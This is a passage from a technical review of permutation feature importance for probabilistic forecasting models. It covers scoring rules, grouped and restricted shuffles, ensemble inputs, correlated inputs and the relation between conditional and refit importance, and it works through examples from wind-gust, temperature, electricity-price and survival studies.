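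Two of the models are linear regressions with a separate fit for each quantile level. QR-Benchmark uses public data, such as recent prices, demand, and wind and solar forecasts. QR-LASSO adds features of recent trades, including the lowest and highest prices paid in each 15-minute window and the trend of the average price. It also has a penalty that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful inputs towards zero.

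For every input and quantile level, Stylpnopoulos and colleagues shuffled the input 100 times in the 2023 test data and averaged the rise in pinball loss. Their heatmaps have inputs as rows and quantile levels as columns. Each cell's colour shows the rise relative to the largest in its column, so colours are comparable between levels. The raw rise is printed only for the five most important inputs at each level.

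In QR-Benchmark, the latest available price gap was the most important input at almost every quantile level, followed by demand. In QR-LASSO, the trade features dominated instead, mainly in the tails. At the shortest lead time, the highest price paid in the last window was by far the most important input for the highest quantiles, and the lowest price paid was the most important for the lowest quantiles. The price trend and the latest price gap remained important near the centre.

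The heatmap for QR-LASSO at 30 minutes shows how uneven the pattern can be. A dash marks an input outside the top five at that level:

| Input | 5% | 25% | 55% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price, 45 to 30 minutes before delivery | – | – | 3.1 | 12.3 | 31.8 |
| Lowest price, same window | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 10.9 | 32.7 |
| Trend of the average price | 2.0 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 11.3 | – |
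| Latest available price gap | 1.5 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 5.8 | – |

At this lead time, the highest and lowest prices matter about equally for the 95% quantile, and neither matters much for the 5% quantile. The regression is probably using the difference between them, which measures how volatile trading has been. If so, the lowest price affects the spread of the upper tail, although it looks like an input that moves the centre.

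Averaging over levels would hide this. Across the ten levels in the heatmap, the price trend has the highest average importance, at least 9.6, while the highest price averages at most 7.4. A ranking by CRPS would therefore probably put the trend first. A trader worried about price spikes would want the ranking at the 95% level, where the trend is not in the top five.

Good forecasts did not require trade data, despite its high importance in QR-LASSO. Compared with QR-Benchmark, QR-LASSO reduced the mean pinball loss by 20.4%, 16.0% and 6.9% at the three lead times. A more flexible model without trade data, which combines one normal distribution for electricity surpluses with another for shortages, achieved reductions of 18.5%, 15.2% and 8.3%. Adding trade data to that model increased these reductions by less than two percentage points, but also made large errors slightly rarer.

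### Events, survival times and extremes

Sometimes the user only needs the probability of one event, such as a temperature below freezing or a price above a limit. The Brier score then measures importance for that event alone. In the two-input example, consider the events Y > 0, which happens half the time, and Y > 4, which happens in about 2% of cases:

| Event | Importance of X₁ | Importance of X₂ | X₂ as a share of X₁ |
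|---|---|---|---|
| Y > 0 | 0.115 | 0.006 | 6% |
| Y > 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0012 | 61% |

The width barely affects the probability of exceeding a central value, but it strongly affects the probability of an extreme. In a typical case, where X₁ is near zero, the probability of exceeding 4 is about 2% when s is 2 and 0.003% when s is 1.

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, and the thresholds near the centre contribute most. A threshold-weighted CRPS includes a weight w(z) chosen by the analyst:

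weighted CRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

If w is 1 above a limit and 0 below it, only the upper tail counts. The score is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because two forecasts that agree above the limit receive the same score even if they differ below it. This is the natural score for inputs that affect the risk of a storm or a price spike. In the example, it would give X₂ far more weight relative to X₁ than the plain CRPS does. However, the result would be noisy, because only about 20 of 1,000 test outcomes would exceed 4, and these would largely determine it.

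To measure importance for extreme outcomes, the analyst should weight the thresholds in the CRPS and keep every case. If the plain CRPS is calculated only from cases with extreme outcomes, it is no longer a proper score. Among cases selected because Y exceeded 4, the best-scoring forecast puts all its probability above 4, so a shuffle that exaggerates the forecasts could seem to improve them.

Survival forecasts give the probability that an event, such as death from a disease, will have happened by each future time. The Brier score at time t grades that probability against whether the event has happened by then. Some patients leave a study before time t, so their status at t is unknown. The usual remedy gives extra weight to patients whose status is known but who were likely to leave early. Averaging the Brier score over a range of times gives the integrated Brier score. With complete follow-up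 and a single type of event, the integrated Brier score equals the CRPS of the forecast survival time, cut off at the last time in the range and divided by the length of the range.

*A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* uses this integrated score and includes the METABRIC dataset, which follows 1,936 people with breast cancer. About 33% died of the disease and 25% of other causes, the competing risk. For the risk of death from breast cancer, chemotherapy was the most important input in all six models, followed by two gene indicators, MKI67 and PGR.

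The integrated score spreads its weight over the whole follow-up period, up to 21 years in this dataset. A doctor interested in five-year survival could use the Brier score at five years instead, and the ranking might change. Raw values from different times are not directly comparable, because the Brier score has a lower ceiling when few events have happened. The paper also mentions the area under the curve, which measures how well the model orders patients by risk, as a possible target. It ignores calibration, so an input that corrects everyone's risk by the same amount would get zero importance.

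### Why the ensemble's standard deviation scored near zero

In the temperature networks of Rasp and Lerch, the ensemble mean was by far the most important input. The standard deviation of the temperature ensemble was not important, even though it should be a natural input for predicting spread. Similarly, in the German wind-gust study, shuffling the standard deviation of the gust ensemble had no noticeable effect in either of the two networks that received it.

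One possible explanation, which Rasp and Lerch favour, is that the input carries little information. Over the test year, the ensemble's standard deviation had a correlation of only 0.15 with the forecast error. The ensemble was also far too narrow, with a ratio of spread to error of 0.51, which the networks raised to 0.95. The corrected spread had a correlation of only 0.39 with the raw spread, and Rasp and Lerch infer that the networks mostly added a fixed amount to the raw spread.

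However, 0.15 is less damning than it looks, because a single error is a very noisy measure of spread. In the two-input example, X₂ determines the standard deviation completely, and its correlation with the size of the error is still only 0.39. For normal errors in general, let c be the standard deviation of the true width across cases, divided by its mean. The correlation between the width and the size of the error is then

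0.80c / √(0.36 + c²)

A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a c of about 0.12, which means the true uncertainty would typically vary modestly, by about 12%, from case to case.

The other reading is that the CRPS is insensitive to spread. A small error of width raises the CRPS in proportion to its square, and for a calibrated normal forecast this leads to a simple rule:

relative permutation importance of a spread input ≈ c²/2

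With c at 0.12, shuffling the input would raise the mean CRPS by about 0.7%. For Rasp and Lerch's best network, which had a mean CRPS of 0.78 °C, that is about 0.005 °C. Their importance chart had to show the ensemble mean at a tenth of its true value to fit in the other inputs, so an effect this small would be invisible. Even a c of 0.3 would give a relative importance of less than 5%.

The calculation suggests that the signal is weak and that the CRPS turns a weak signal about spread into a tiny number, so both readings are partly right. The wind-gust study provides further evidence that the input has some use. Its gradient-boosting model has separate coefficients for the location and the scale of the forecast, and the ensemble's standard deviation was generally the most important input for the scale. Measuring importance separately for location and scale therefore shows an effect that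 the overall CRPS hides. However, the networks forecast better without the standard deviations of the other weather variables, so those inputs probably did carry little usable information.

A third possibility is that the input is informative but the model has not learned to use it. Permutation importance cannot distinguish this case from an uninformative input. With little extra computation, an analyst can narrow down the explanation by scoring the same shuffled forecasts again with the log score or with the pinball loss at extreme levels. If the importance becomes substantial, the CRPS was insensitive to the input's effect. If it stays near zero, the model hardly uses the input, and only a different or retrained model can show whether the input is informative.

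### Measuring the forecast alone: entropy

Another way to look for spread inputs is to ignore the outcomes and record how the forecast's uncertainty changes. Wood, Papamarkou and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty*, define two measures. Likelihood-PFI is ordinary permutation importance with the log score. Entropy-PFI is the average rise in the entropy of the forecast when an input is shuffled. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a normal distribution it depends only on the standard deviation:

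entropy = ½ + ½ log(2πσ²)

In the two-input example, entropy-PFI gives both inputs an importance of exactly zero, although X₂ alone controls the uncertainty. Narrow forecasts have an entropy of 1.42 and wide ones 2.11, with an average of 1.77. Shuffling X₂ makes some forecasts wider and equally many narrower, so the average stays the same. Shuffling X₁ does not change the width of any forecast, so it leaves the average unchanged too.

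Wood and colleagues prove that an input's entropy importance is zero whenever it is independent of all the other inputs. Shuffling such an input produces rows from the same population, so the average entropy cannot change. The argument fails for a score, because a score also depends on the outcome, which still belongs to the original row. If the shuffle preserves each input's relationship to the other inputs, the entropy importance is zero for every input.

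Entropy importance mainly shows whether inputs share information. If two inputs are strongly correlated, shuffling one produces unfamiliar combinations, and many models then give wider forecasts. Wood and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on five inputs. Four of them formed two pairs, each with a correlation of 0.8, and the fifth was independent. For a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty normally grows away from its training data, the fifth input had a higher log-score importance than the paired inputs but almost no entropy importance, while the paired inputs had clearly positive entropy importances.

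The same contrast appeared in a concrete dataset, where age was the most important input by log score in both a Gaussian process and a neural network, but its entropy importance was close to zero. Wood and colleagues checked the explanation by training a random forest to predict each input from the others. The forest could not reliably predict age until they also gave it the outcome, so age carried information about the outcome that the other inputs lacked.

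An entropy importance near zero has at least three possible causes: the model may ignore the input, the input may be independent of the others, or every forecast may have the same width. If every forecast is normal with the same width, the log-score importance is the squared-error importance times a constant, and permutation importance cannot identify inputs that change the spread, whichever scoring rule is used.

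Averaging hides the effect of X₂, but looking at its values separately can reveal it. Wood and colleagues set an input to one value in every test case, average the entropy, and repeat this for other values. In the two-input example, the curve for X₂ jumps from 1.42 to 2.11, while the curve for X₁ is flat at 1.77. In the concrete data, the curve for age varied visibly even though age had near-zero entropy importance. These curves can mislead, because fixing an input's value can create combinations of inputs that never occur. In one simulation, Wood and colleagues placed all the data around the border of a square, and the curve rose for middle values because the model was uncertain about the empty interior. Plotting a separate curve for each test case showed that the rise came only from cases whose other input was also in the middle.

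## Choosing what to shuffle: single inputs, groups and parts of an input

Permutation importance depends on what the analyst shuffles as well as on the score. If a model receives one quantity through several inputs, shuffling one of them removes only part of the information about that quantity. An ensemble is a single input with many properties, and the analyst may want to know which of them the model uses. The result also depends on where the replacement values come from, because a value from another season or station differs from the original in more than the day's weather.

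### Shuffling several inputs together

Joint shuffling applies the same permutation to a whole set of inputs. In Schulz and Lerch's formula, case j takes every input in the set from case π(j) and keeps its own values for all other inputs. Each case therefore receives a combination of values that occurred together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a single input.

Schulz and Lerch shuffled all the inputs derived from the gust ensemble together, because the three wind-gust networks receive the ensemble in different forms. Two use its mean and standard deviation, while the quantile network uses all 20 members, sorted from lowest to highest, so shuffling a single input would not be comparable across the networks. When shuffled as a group, the ensemble inputs were the most important source of information in all three networks, with only minor differences between them. Schulz and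 Lerch also shuffled the quantile network's sorted members one at a time and found that the lowest and highest mattered most.

*From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* (2024), a study of bicycle traffic, treats grouped importances as comparable only within one model. The wind-gust comparison across the three networks is easier to justify, because it uses relative importances and the networks have nearly equal baselines, with a mean CRPS of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.86 m/s.

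Joint shuffling is also the right choice for categories. A model often receives a category such as the season as four columns of zeros and ones, one per season (one-hot coding). If the analyst shuffles only the winter column, every row that changes ends up with either no season or two, which is impossible. With four equally common seasons, this happens to 37.5% of the rows. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023), which works with emergency medicine data that has one-hot columns, treats the columns of each category as a single group in its permutation tests.

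Adding up single importances does not give the importance of a group. *From Counting Stations to City-Wide Estimates* gives one reason: while the analyst shuffles one input, the model still has the others. Take the earlier example, Y = X + noise, and two models that both issue the ideal forecast N(X, 1). The first receives X twice, as two identical inputs, and averages them. The second receives the air pressure at two towns and uses the difference between them, which equals X. The pressure at the second town has a standard deviation of 2 and is independent of X. The CRPS importances are:

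| Model | First input alone | Second input alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages two copies | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 0.467 |
| Uses the difference | 1.636 | 1.395 | 3.030 | 0.467 |

For the first model, the sum is little more than half the joint importance. For the second, it is more than six times the joint importance, because shuffling one pressure alone creates differences three times as large as the real ones. The permutation must also be the same for every input in the group. If the two copies were shuffled with different permutations, the first model would average two unrelated values, and the importance would be 0.364 instead of 0.467.

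One can also retrain the model without a group instead of shuffling it. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) compares the two approaches and leans towards shuffling when the groups are almost uncorrelated, because shuffling takes less computing time. Retraining once per group may also be feasible, since there are fewer groups than inputs.

### Two meanings of "multi-pass"

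Schulz and Lerch call their joint shuffle "multi-pass permutation importance" and cite a 2019 article by the meteorologist Amy McGovern and co-authors. *Permutation Importance*, a guide to the Python package scikit-explain, cites the same article but uses the term for a method that shuffles inputs one after another. The analyst shuffles each input alone, finds the one that worsens the score most, leaves it shuffled, and repeats the search among the remaining inputs.

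*Permutation Importance*, the documentation of the PermutationImportance package, calls Breiman's original method "singlepass". It calls the sequential method, which Lakshmanan and colleagues published in 2015, "multipass" because it applies Breiman's method repeatedly. For 60 inputs, the full sequence takes 1,830 rounds of shuffled forecasts instead of 60. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) describes a variant that needs less computation because it takes the order from the single pass and then shuffles the inputs cumulatively in that order. The tutorial also distinguishes a backward version, which starts from intact data, from a forward version, which starts with every input shuffled and restores them one at a time.

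Sequential shuffling doesn't always account fully for correlation between inputs, although *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (2024) presents it as a way to do so. Suppose that Y = X + 0.8Z + noise, where X, Z and the noise are independent standard normal variables, and that the model again receives X as two copies and averages them. Z has a single-pass importance of 0.317 and each copy of X has 0.133, so the backward version shuffles Z first. Shuffling one copy then adds 0.106 to the mean CRPS, and shuffling the other adds a further 0.193. The second copy's importance is now higher than its single-pass value, but the final order is still Z, copy, copy. The forward version also puts Z first. Shuffling the two copies together gives them a joint importance of 0.467, which correctly ranks X as a whole well above Z.

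Joint shuffling measures how much the forecasts depend on a group of inputs that the analyst has chosen in advance, while sequential shuffling searches at each step for the input whose shuffling worsens the forecasts most. Weather researchers call both methods "multi-pass", so a reader has to check which procedure a study used.

### Cases ordered in time and space

A full shuffle moves values among all dates, hours and stations. A mountain station in July can receive a temperature from a lowland station in January. The score then worsens both because the model loses the day's forecast and because it receives a value from the wrong season, hour or place, and the resulting importance combines the two effects.

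Shuffling an input across the whole year can give a much larger importance than shuffling it only among days at the same point in the season. Suppose the ensemble mean temperature at one station has a seasonal component with a standard deviation of 6 °C and a day-to-day component with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The ideal forecast is centred on the ensemble mean and has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If all the components are normal, a full shuffle gives an importance of 6.06 °C, while shuffling within the season gives 2.09 °C. About two thirds of the first number comes from using values from the wrong time of year. The second number is more useful to a weather service that wants to know what the daily simulation contributes, since the service always knows the date.

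Other restrictions keep other kinds of information:

| Values move among | Kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | Only the overall distribution of values | Season, hour, station, the day's weather |
| Days, at the same station and hour | Station, hour | Season, the day's weather |
| Days of one month, at the same station and hour | Station, hour, season | Weather of the particular day |
| Stations, on the same day and hour | Season, hour, the general weather of the day | Differences between stations |
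| Whole weeks, at the same station | Station, the sequence of values within each week | Season, weather of the particular week |

Shuffling whole weeks suits models that read several consecutive days at once, because shuffling single days would give them sequences with abrupt changes that real weather doesn't have.

Restricted shuffles can also give an input zero importance regardless of how the model uses it. A station's altitude doesn't change from day to day, so shuffling it among days at the same station leaves every forecast unchanged. Shuffling the day of the year among stations on the same day also has no effect. Small groups cause a milder problem, because some cases keep their own values. In a group of k cases, a random shuffle gives each case its own value back with probability 1/k, so on average about 3% of cases are unaltered in a group of 30 days and half in a group of two.

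The design of the model can also restrict the shuffle. Schulz and Lerch's networks each cover one lead time, and all of the weather simulations start at midnight UTC. Each network's data therefore come from a single hour of the day, so shuffling cannot move a noon value of solar radiation to midnight. With a single network for all lead times, the analyst would have to shuffle within each hour to get the same effect.

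Shuffling needs more care when a model takes input from many stations at once. Feik, Lerch and Stühmer (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, correct temperature forecasts at 122 European stations with a network that treats each day as a graph. Every combination of station and ensemble member is a point in the graph, and links connect the points of stations less than 100 km apart. Shuffling an input across all points of all days could mix temperatures from January and July in one graph.

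Feik and colleagues therefore shuffle in two steps. First, they permute the days, so that day t takes its values from day π(t). Then they permute the values within each day across all pairs of station and member. Every graph still contains the values of one real day, and each station identifier appears equally often in it. The shuffle breaks the link between the values and their original date, station and member.

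As a side effect, the second step can build one station's ensemble from members that belong to many different stations, so the ensemble's spread reflects geography instead of forecast uncertainty. Some of the importance measured for the temperature inputs probably comes from this unrealistic spread.

Feik and colleagues measured relative importance in ten training runs and scaled the results to shares of the total. The three most important inputs were the temperature two metres above the ground and its maximum and minimum over the past six hours. Their individual shares varied substantially with lead time, but their sum was always about 62%. The network apparently relies on near-surface temperature and switches between the three inputs that describe it. Shuffling the three together would measure that reliance directly. Soil temperature, the station identifier and altitude followed, and all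 six inputs together accounted for roughly 80% of the total.

### Shuffling an ensemble as one input

An ensemble forecast of one variable is a set of values, and a network can take the whole set as input instead of its mean and standard deviation. Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, built such networks and worked out which properties of the ensemble the networks use. The networks are "permutation-invariant" in the sense that their forecasts do not depend on the order in which the ensemble members are listed.

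They tested two network families. Encoder-decoder networks process each member separately, merge the results into one summary and turn it into a forecast. Set transformers let the members influence one another before merging them. Each family had one version that outputs a truncated logistic distribution and one that outputs quantiles. The networks forecast the German wind gusts, with 20 members and lead times of 6, 12 and 18 hours, and European temperature, with lead times of one, three and five days. Both families forecast about as well as networks that received only summaries of the ensemble. For gusts at six hours, for example, every version had a mean CRPS of 0.79 or 0.80 m/s.

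When an ensemble input is shuffled, each case receives another case's values, which must then be assigned to its members. The assignment matters because each member is a complete simulation, and the member with the strongest wind may also have the lowest pressure. Höhlein and colleagues define two versions of the shuffle. The fully random shuffle assigns the borrowed values to members at random. The rank-preserving shuffle gives the highest borrowed value to the member that originally had the highest value, the second highest to the member that had the second highest, and so on.

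Suppose members A, B and C forecast 10, 12 and 11 °C, and the borrowed values are 3, 5 and 7 °C. The rank-preserving shuffle gives 3 to A, 7 to B and 5 to C. The fully random shuffle may give any of the six arrangements. The rank-preserving shuffle keeps the order of the members in relation to the other variables, so the difference between the two importances shows how much the network depends on that order. The difference was very small, and Höhlein and colleagues used only the rank-preserving shuffle in the rest of their analysis.

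### Keeping one property of the ensemble

To find out which property of an ensemble matters, the analyst can shuffle everything except that property. Höhlein and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Choose a summary statistic, such as the ensemble mean, and calculate it for every case.
2. Rank the cases by the statistic and divide them into 100 bins of equal size.
3. Shuffle the ensembles only within each bin.
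4. Compare the rise in the mean CRPS with the rise after an unrestricted shuffle.

A case then receives an ensemble with nearly the same mean but with the spread and other details of another case. The number of bins is a compromise, because wide bins preserve the statistic poorly and very narrow bins contain so few cases that the shuffle changes little. Höhlein and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with larger and smaller bins. For variables such as rainfall, which is often exactly zero, they ranked the distinct values of the statistic so that bins with many ties still had some variation.

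The comparison in the fourth step is a ratio:

ratio = (CRPS after the shuffle within bins − baseline) / (CRPS after the full shuffle − baseline)

Read literally, it gives the share of the lost skill that is still missing when the statistic is kept. Höhlein and colleagues, however, describe a value of 1 as complete restoration and 0 as an uninformative statistic. That description fits the opposite quantity:

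restored share = 1 − ratio

In the two-input example from the choice of scoring rules, suppose that X₁ and s are now the mean and standard deviation of an ensemble. A full shuffle replaces both. Shuffling within narrow bins of the mean keeps X₁ nearly unchanged and replaces s, and shuffling within narrow bins of the standard deviation does the reverse.

| Property kept | Rise in CRPS | Restored share | Rise in log score | Restored share |
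|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 0% | 0.906 | 0% |
| Mean | 0.046 | 88% | 0.281 | 69% |
| Standard deviation | 0.367 | 7% | 0.625 | 31% |

For the CRPS, the ratio for the mean is 0.046 / 0.393 = 0.12, so keeping the mean restores 88% of the lost skill. Keeping the standard deviation restores only 7%, although it alone determines the width of the forecast. Under the log score, keeping the standard deviation restores 31%. So a small restored share for a measure of spread under the CRPS doesn't prove that the network ignores the spread.

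The ratio is unreliable for unimportant inputs. If a full shuffle raises the mean CRPS by only 0.002, an error of 0.002 in the numerator changes the ratio by 1. The supplement reproduced in Höhlein's *Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis of Numerical Weather Predictions* (2024) reports extreme outliers of this kind, all for inputs of limited importance. The charts show the median and interquartile range over 20 separately trained networks. This limits the influence of a single bad run but does not make the ratio meaningful for a negligible input.

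Ensemble statistics overlap. An ensemble with a high mean usually has a high maximum, so a shuffle that preserves one largely preserves the other. To check this, Höhlein and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each of eight statistics before and after each restricted shuffle. Shuffling within bins of the mean preserved the minimum and maximum well but randomised the range, skewness and kurtosis (measures of width, asymmetry and tail weight).

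### Results for wind gusts and temperature

In the wind-gust task, the ensemble forecast of the gusts themselves was by far the most important input. Temperatures at various heights, solar radiation and winds further up contributed less. The restored shares separated this main input from the secondary ones:

| Input | Task | Effect of keeping the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ground temperature, temperature at 1,000 hPa, geopotential at 850 hPa | Wind gusts | Restored most of the lost skill |
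| Wind speed at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up | Wind gusts | Restored much of it, but not all |
| Wind gust | Wind gusts | Not sufficient, nor was any other single statistic |
| Temperature at 2 m | Temperature | Similar to the wind gust, but more effective at longer lead times |

Geopotential measures the height of a pressure level. For inputs like those in the first row, the mean contains nearly all the information the networks use. This agrees with Schulz and Lerch's finding that their networks forecast better without the standard deviations of the secondary variables.

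For the gusts, the networks of both families use details of the ensemble that no single number captures. The table of restored shares above shows that this would be true even if they used only its mean and standard deviation. To test whether they do, the analyst could divide the cases into ten bins by mean, divide each bin into ten by standard deviation, and shuffle within the 100 smaller bins. A restored share close to 100% would mean that the two summaries are enough.

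For temperature, keeping the ensemble mean restored more skill at a lead time of five days than at one day, both for the main input and for the others. Höhlein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble becomes less reliable as the lead time grows, which would make its finer details less useful to the network.

Overlap between statistics explains a few results that seem to show that spread matters. For solar radiation at a lead time of six hours, preserving measures of spread during shuffling restored much of the skill. There is often no sunlight at that lead time, so many ensembles consist entirely of zeros. Their mean and spread are both zero, so bins based on either statistic keep these cases together.

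Encoder-decoder networks concentrated importance on the strongest inputs, such as the gusts and the temperatures near the ground, while set transformers spread it more evenly. In the temperature task, only the set transformers made noticeable use of the total water and water vapour in the air column. Höhlein and colleagues think this may partly explain why the two kinds of network responded differently to moving from the 11-member ensembles used in training to 51-member ensembles. On the larger ensembles, the set transformers had a mean CRPS of 0.62 °C for one-day forecasts, compared with 0.64 °C for the encoder-decoder networks. The choice between a logistic distribution and quantiles barely affected the importances.

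Set transformers and encoder-decoder networks take more computation to train than networks that use summaries of the inputs, and their forecasts were hardly better. Höhlein and colleagues therefore propose using the larger networks to find out which properties of the inputs matter, then training a smaller network on those properties alone. When an input is shuffled within bins, the bins can also be built from other inputs instead of a summary of the shuffled one, which is one way to deal with correlation between inputs.

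### Which shuffle answers which question

| Question | Shuffle |
|---|---|
| How much do the forecasts depend on this one input? | The input alone, across all cases |
| How much do they depend on everything the model receives about one quantity? | All summaries or members of that quantity, with one permutation |
| How much do they depend on a category? | All of its one-hot columns, with one permutation |
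| Which input is the most costly to lose once others are gone? | Inputs one after another, each left shuffled |
| What does the day's value add to season, hour and station? | Among days of the same month, at the same station and hour |
| How much do differences between stations matter? | Among stations, on the same day and hour |
| How much does a model that reads all stations at once depend on an input? | Two steps: whole days first, then stations and members within each day |
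| Does it matter which ensemble member has which value? | Fully random and rank-preserving shuffles, compared |
| Is the ensemble mean enough? | Within bins of the mean, compared with a full shuffle |

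## Correlated inputs: impossible cases and shared information

The inputs of a forecasting model are usually correlated. For example, an ensemble's forecast of the temperature near the ground rises and falls with its forecast of the temperature a kilometre higher. This causes two problems for permutation importance. First, shuffling one of these inputs creates combinations that never occur, so the model has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data. Second, the inputs share information, and an input's importance can be defined to include the shared part or leave it out. This ambiguity would remain even with a perfect model.

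### Shared information

Take three standard normal inputs. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, X₃ is independent of both, and the outcome is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + 0.6X₃ + noise

with standard normal noise. The model issues the ideal forecast, a normal distribution with mean X₁ + X₂ + 0.6X₃ and variance 1. It uses the same correct formula for every combination of inputs, so extrapolation does no harm here.

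Unrestricted shuffling moves the values of X₁ among all cases. Conditional shuffling moves them only among cases with the same X₂ and X₃. Refit importance is the rise in the score when a new model has to forecast without X₁. Under the CRPS, the three give:

| Input | Unrestricted shuffling | Conditional shuffling | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.467 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| X₂ | 0.467 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
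| X₃ | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 1.344 | 1.344 | 0.672 |

Unrestricted shuffling ranks X₁ and X₂ well ahead of X₃, while the conditional and refit measures rank X₃ first. Both rankings are valid, and they differ because X₂ accounts for 81% of the variance of X₁ and the latter two measures include only what each input adds beyond the other. Dropping both X₁ and X₂ because each has a value of only 0.051 would worsen the score by 0.672, more than six times the sum of the two values, so correlated inputs also need a joint importance.

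Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, describe unrestricted and conditional shuffles as tests of two different hypotheses. An unrestricted shuffle breaks an input's links with both the outcome and the other inputs, and breaking either link can produce a positive importance. A conditional shuffle keeps the links among the inputs, so it tests only whether the input is still related to the outcome once the others are known. In their example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher mortality, but the association disappears among patients who were equally ill to begin with.

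An ideal forecast based on the severity of illness does not depend on the complication rate, so even an unrestricted shuffle gives the complication rate an importance of zero. A fitted model may still use it. Random forests are especially prone to this because each split chooses from only a random subset of the inputs. When severity is not in the subset, the complication rate serves as a substitute.

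### Cases the model never saw

In the three-input example, X₁ and X₂ differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.3% of real cases, but in 34% of cases after an unrestricted shuffle of X₁. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the starker example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so its importance depends on whatever the model forecasts for pregnant men.

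Linear models are the harmless case. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares and scored by squared error on its training data, the average importance over all shuffles is

2 × (fitted coefficient)² × variance of the input

The correlation between inputs does not appear in this formula, because a linear model continues in the same straight line outside the data.

Hooker and Mentch then simulated ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, with coefficients 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The first two inputs were either independent or had a correlation parameter of 0.9, and the other eight were always independent. They drew 2,000 cases, fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units, ranked the inputs, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

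When the inputs were independent, all three models ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking didn't change, but the forest and the network ranked those two above the three others with the same coefficient, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2. In a variant with lower coefficients for the correlated pair, more data removed the overstatement of the pair's importance when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

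A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The training cases lie along the diagonal of the square, and there the forest's forecasts correctly depend only on x₁. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other is low, each tree can only average outcomes from one end of the diagonal. Some trees split on x₁ and use one end, while others split on x₂ and use the other. The forest's forecasts there depend on both inputs, so shuffling x₂ makes it look important. Hooker and Mentch found a different mechanism for neural networks. They trained 100 networks on such data, and the networks' predictions differed from one another much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal.

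These simulations used point forecasts. A distributional model can extrapolate the width of its forecast as well as the centre, and networks often output the logarithm of the standard deviation, which magnifies errors. Suppose a network predicts a log standard deviation of X₁ − X₂, with the two inputs correlated at 0.9 as above. In real cases, 95% of the predicted standard deviations lie between 0.4 and 2.4. After an unrestricted shuffle of X₁, the range is 0.06 to 16. The log score would be extremely sensitive to the narrowest of these forecasts.

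### Under the CRPS, conditional shuffling costs twice as much as refitting

In the table for the three-input example, every conditional importance is twice the refit importance. The same factor of two holds for any ideal forecast scored with the CRPS.

Let X be the input of interest and w the values of all the others, and write G(z | X, w) for the true probability that the outcome is at most z. Fix w and the threshold z. The probability G(z | X, w) then varies only with X, so call it A. Conditional shuffling replaces A with A′, an independent draw from the same distribution. Because the divergence of the CRPS is a squared gap between distribution functions, added up over thresholds, the expected loss at this threshold is

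E(A − A′)² = 2 Var(A)

The best possible forecast without X gives the average of A over the values of X that occur together with w. Its expected loss at the same threshold is

E(A − E(A))² = Var(A)

Integrating over z and averaging over w keeps the factor, so

conditional importance = 2 × refit importance

In the example Y = X + noise, X is the only input, so conditional shuffling is the same as ordinary shuffling. The importance of X was 0.467, and the loss from not knowing X was 0.234.

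The argument needs only a divergence that is a squared distance, so it also covers the Brier score, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the squared error of the mean. For squared error, Hooker and Mentch had already found the factor in linear models, and Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that it holds for any model that predicts perfectly in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

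The log score does not follow the rule, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is not a squared distance. In the example, conditional shuffling worsens the score by 1.0, as it did for X₁ in the narrow cases of the earlier two-input example. Refitting without X gives a normal forecast with variance 2 instead of 1, which worsens the score by ½ log 2 = 0.347, so the ratio is 2.9. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, work out this case for predictions that are lists of probabilities, such as forecasts in bins. The conditional importance is the sum of two average divergences, one from the full forecast to the reduced one and one in the opposite direction. For an ideal forecast, the first of these is the refit importance. In the example, the two divergences are 0.347 and 0.653. For weak inputs they are nearly equal, so the ratio is close to 2. If Y = 0.1X + noise, it is 2.01.

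The rule also fails for the pinball loss at a single quantile. In the same example, the loss at the median gives 0.292 for shuffling and 0.165 for refitting, a ratio of 1.8. At the 90% level it gives 0.184 and 0.073, a ratio of 2.5. Averaging over all levels gives the CRPS, for which the ratio is exactly 2.

For a real model with forecast H, the same algebra gives

conditional CRPS importance = 2 × ∫ average Cov(H(z), G(z)) dz

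where the covariance measures how far H and the true G move together as X varies and the other inputs stay fixed. If X adds nothing to the other inputs, G does not move, and the conditional importance is zero however badly the model uses X. If the model ignores X, H does not move, and the importance is zero even if the replacement values come from the wrong distribution. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* calls this property double robustness. For linear models, *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) also derives how fast the bias for an irrelevant input disappears as the estimates improve, and finds quadratic decay for conditional importance but only linear decay for refitting.

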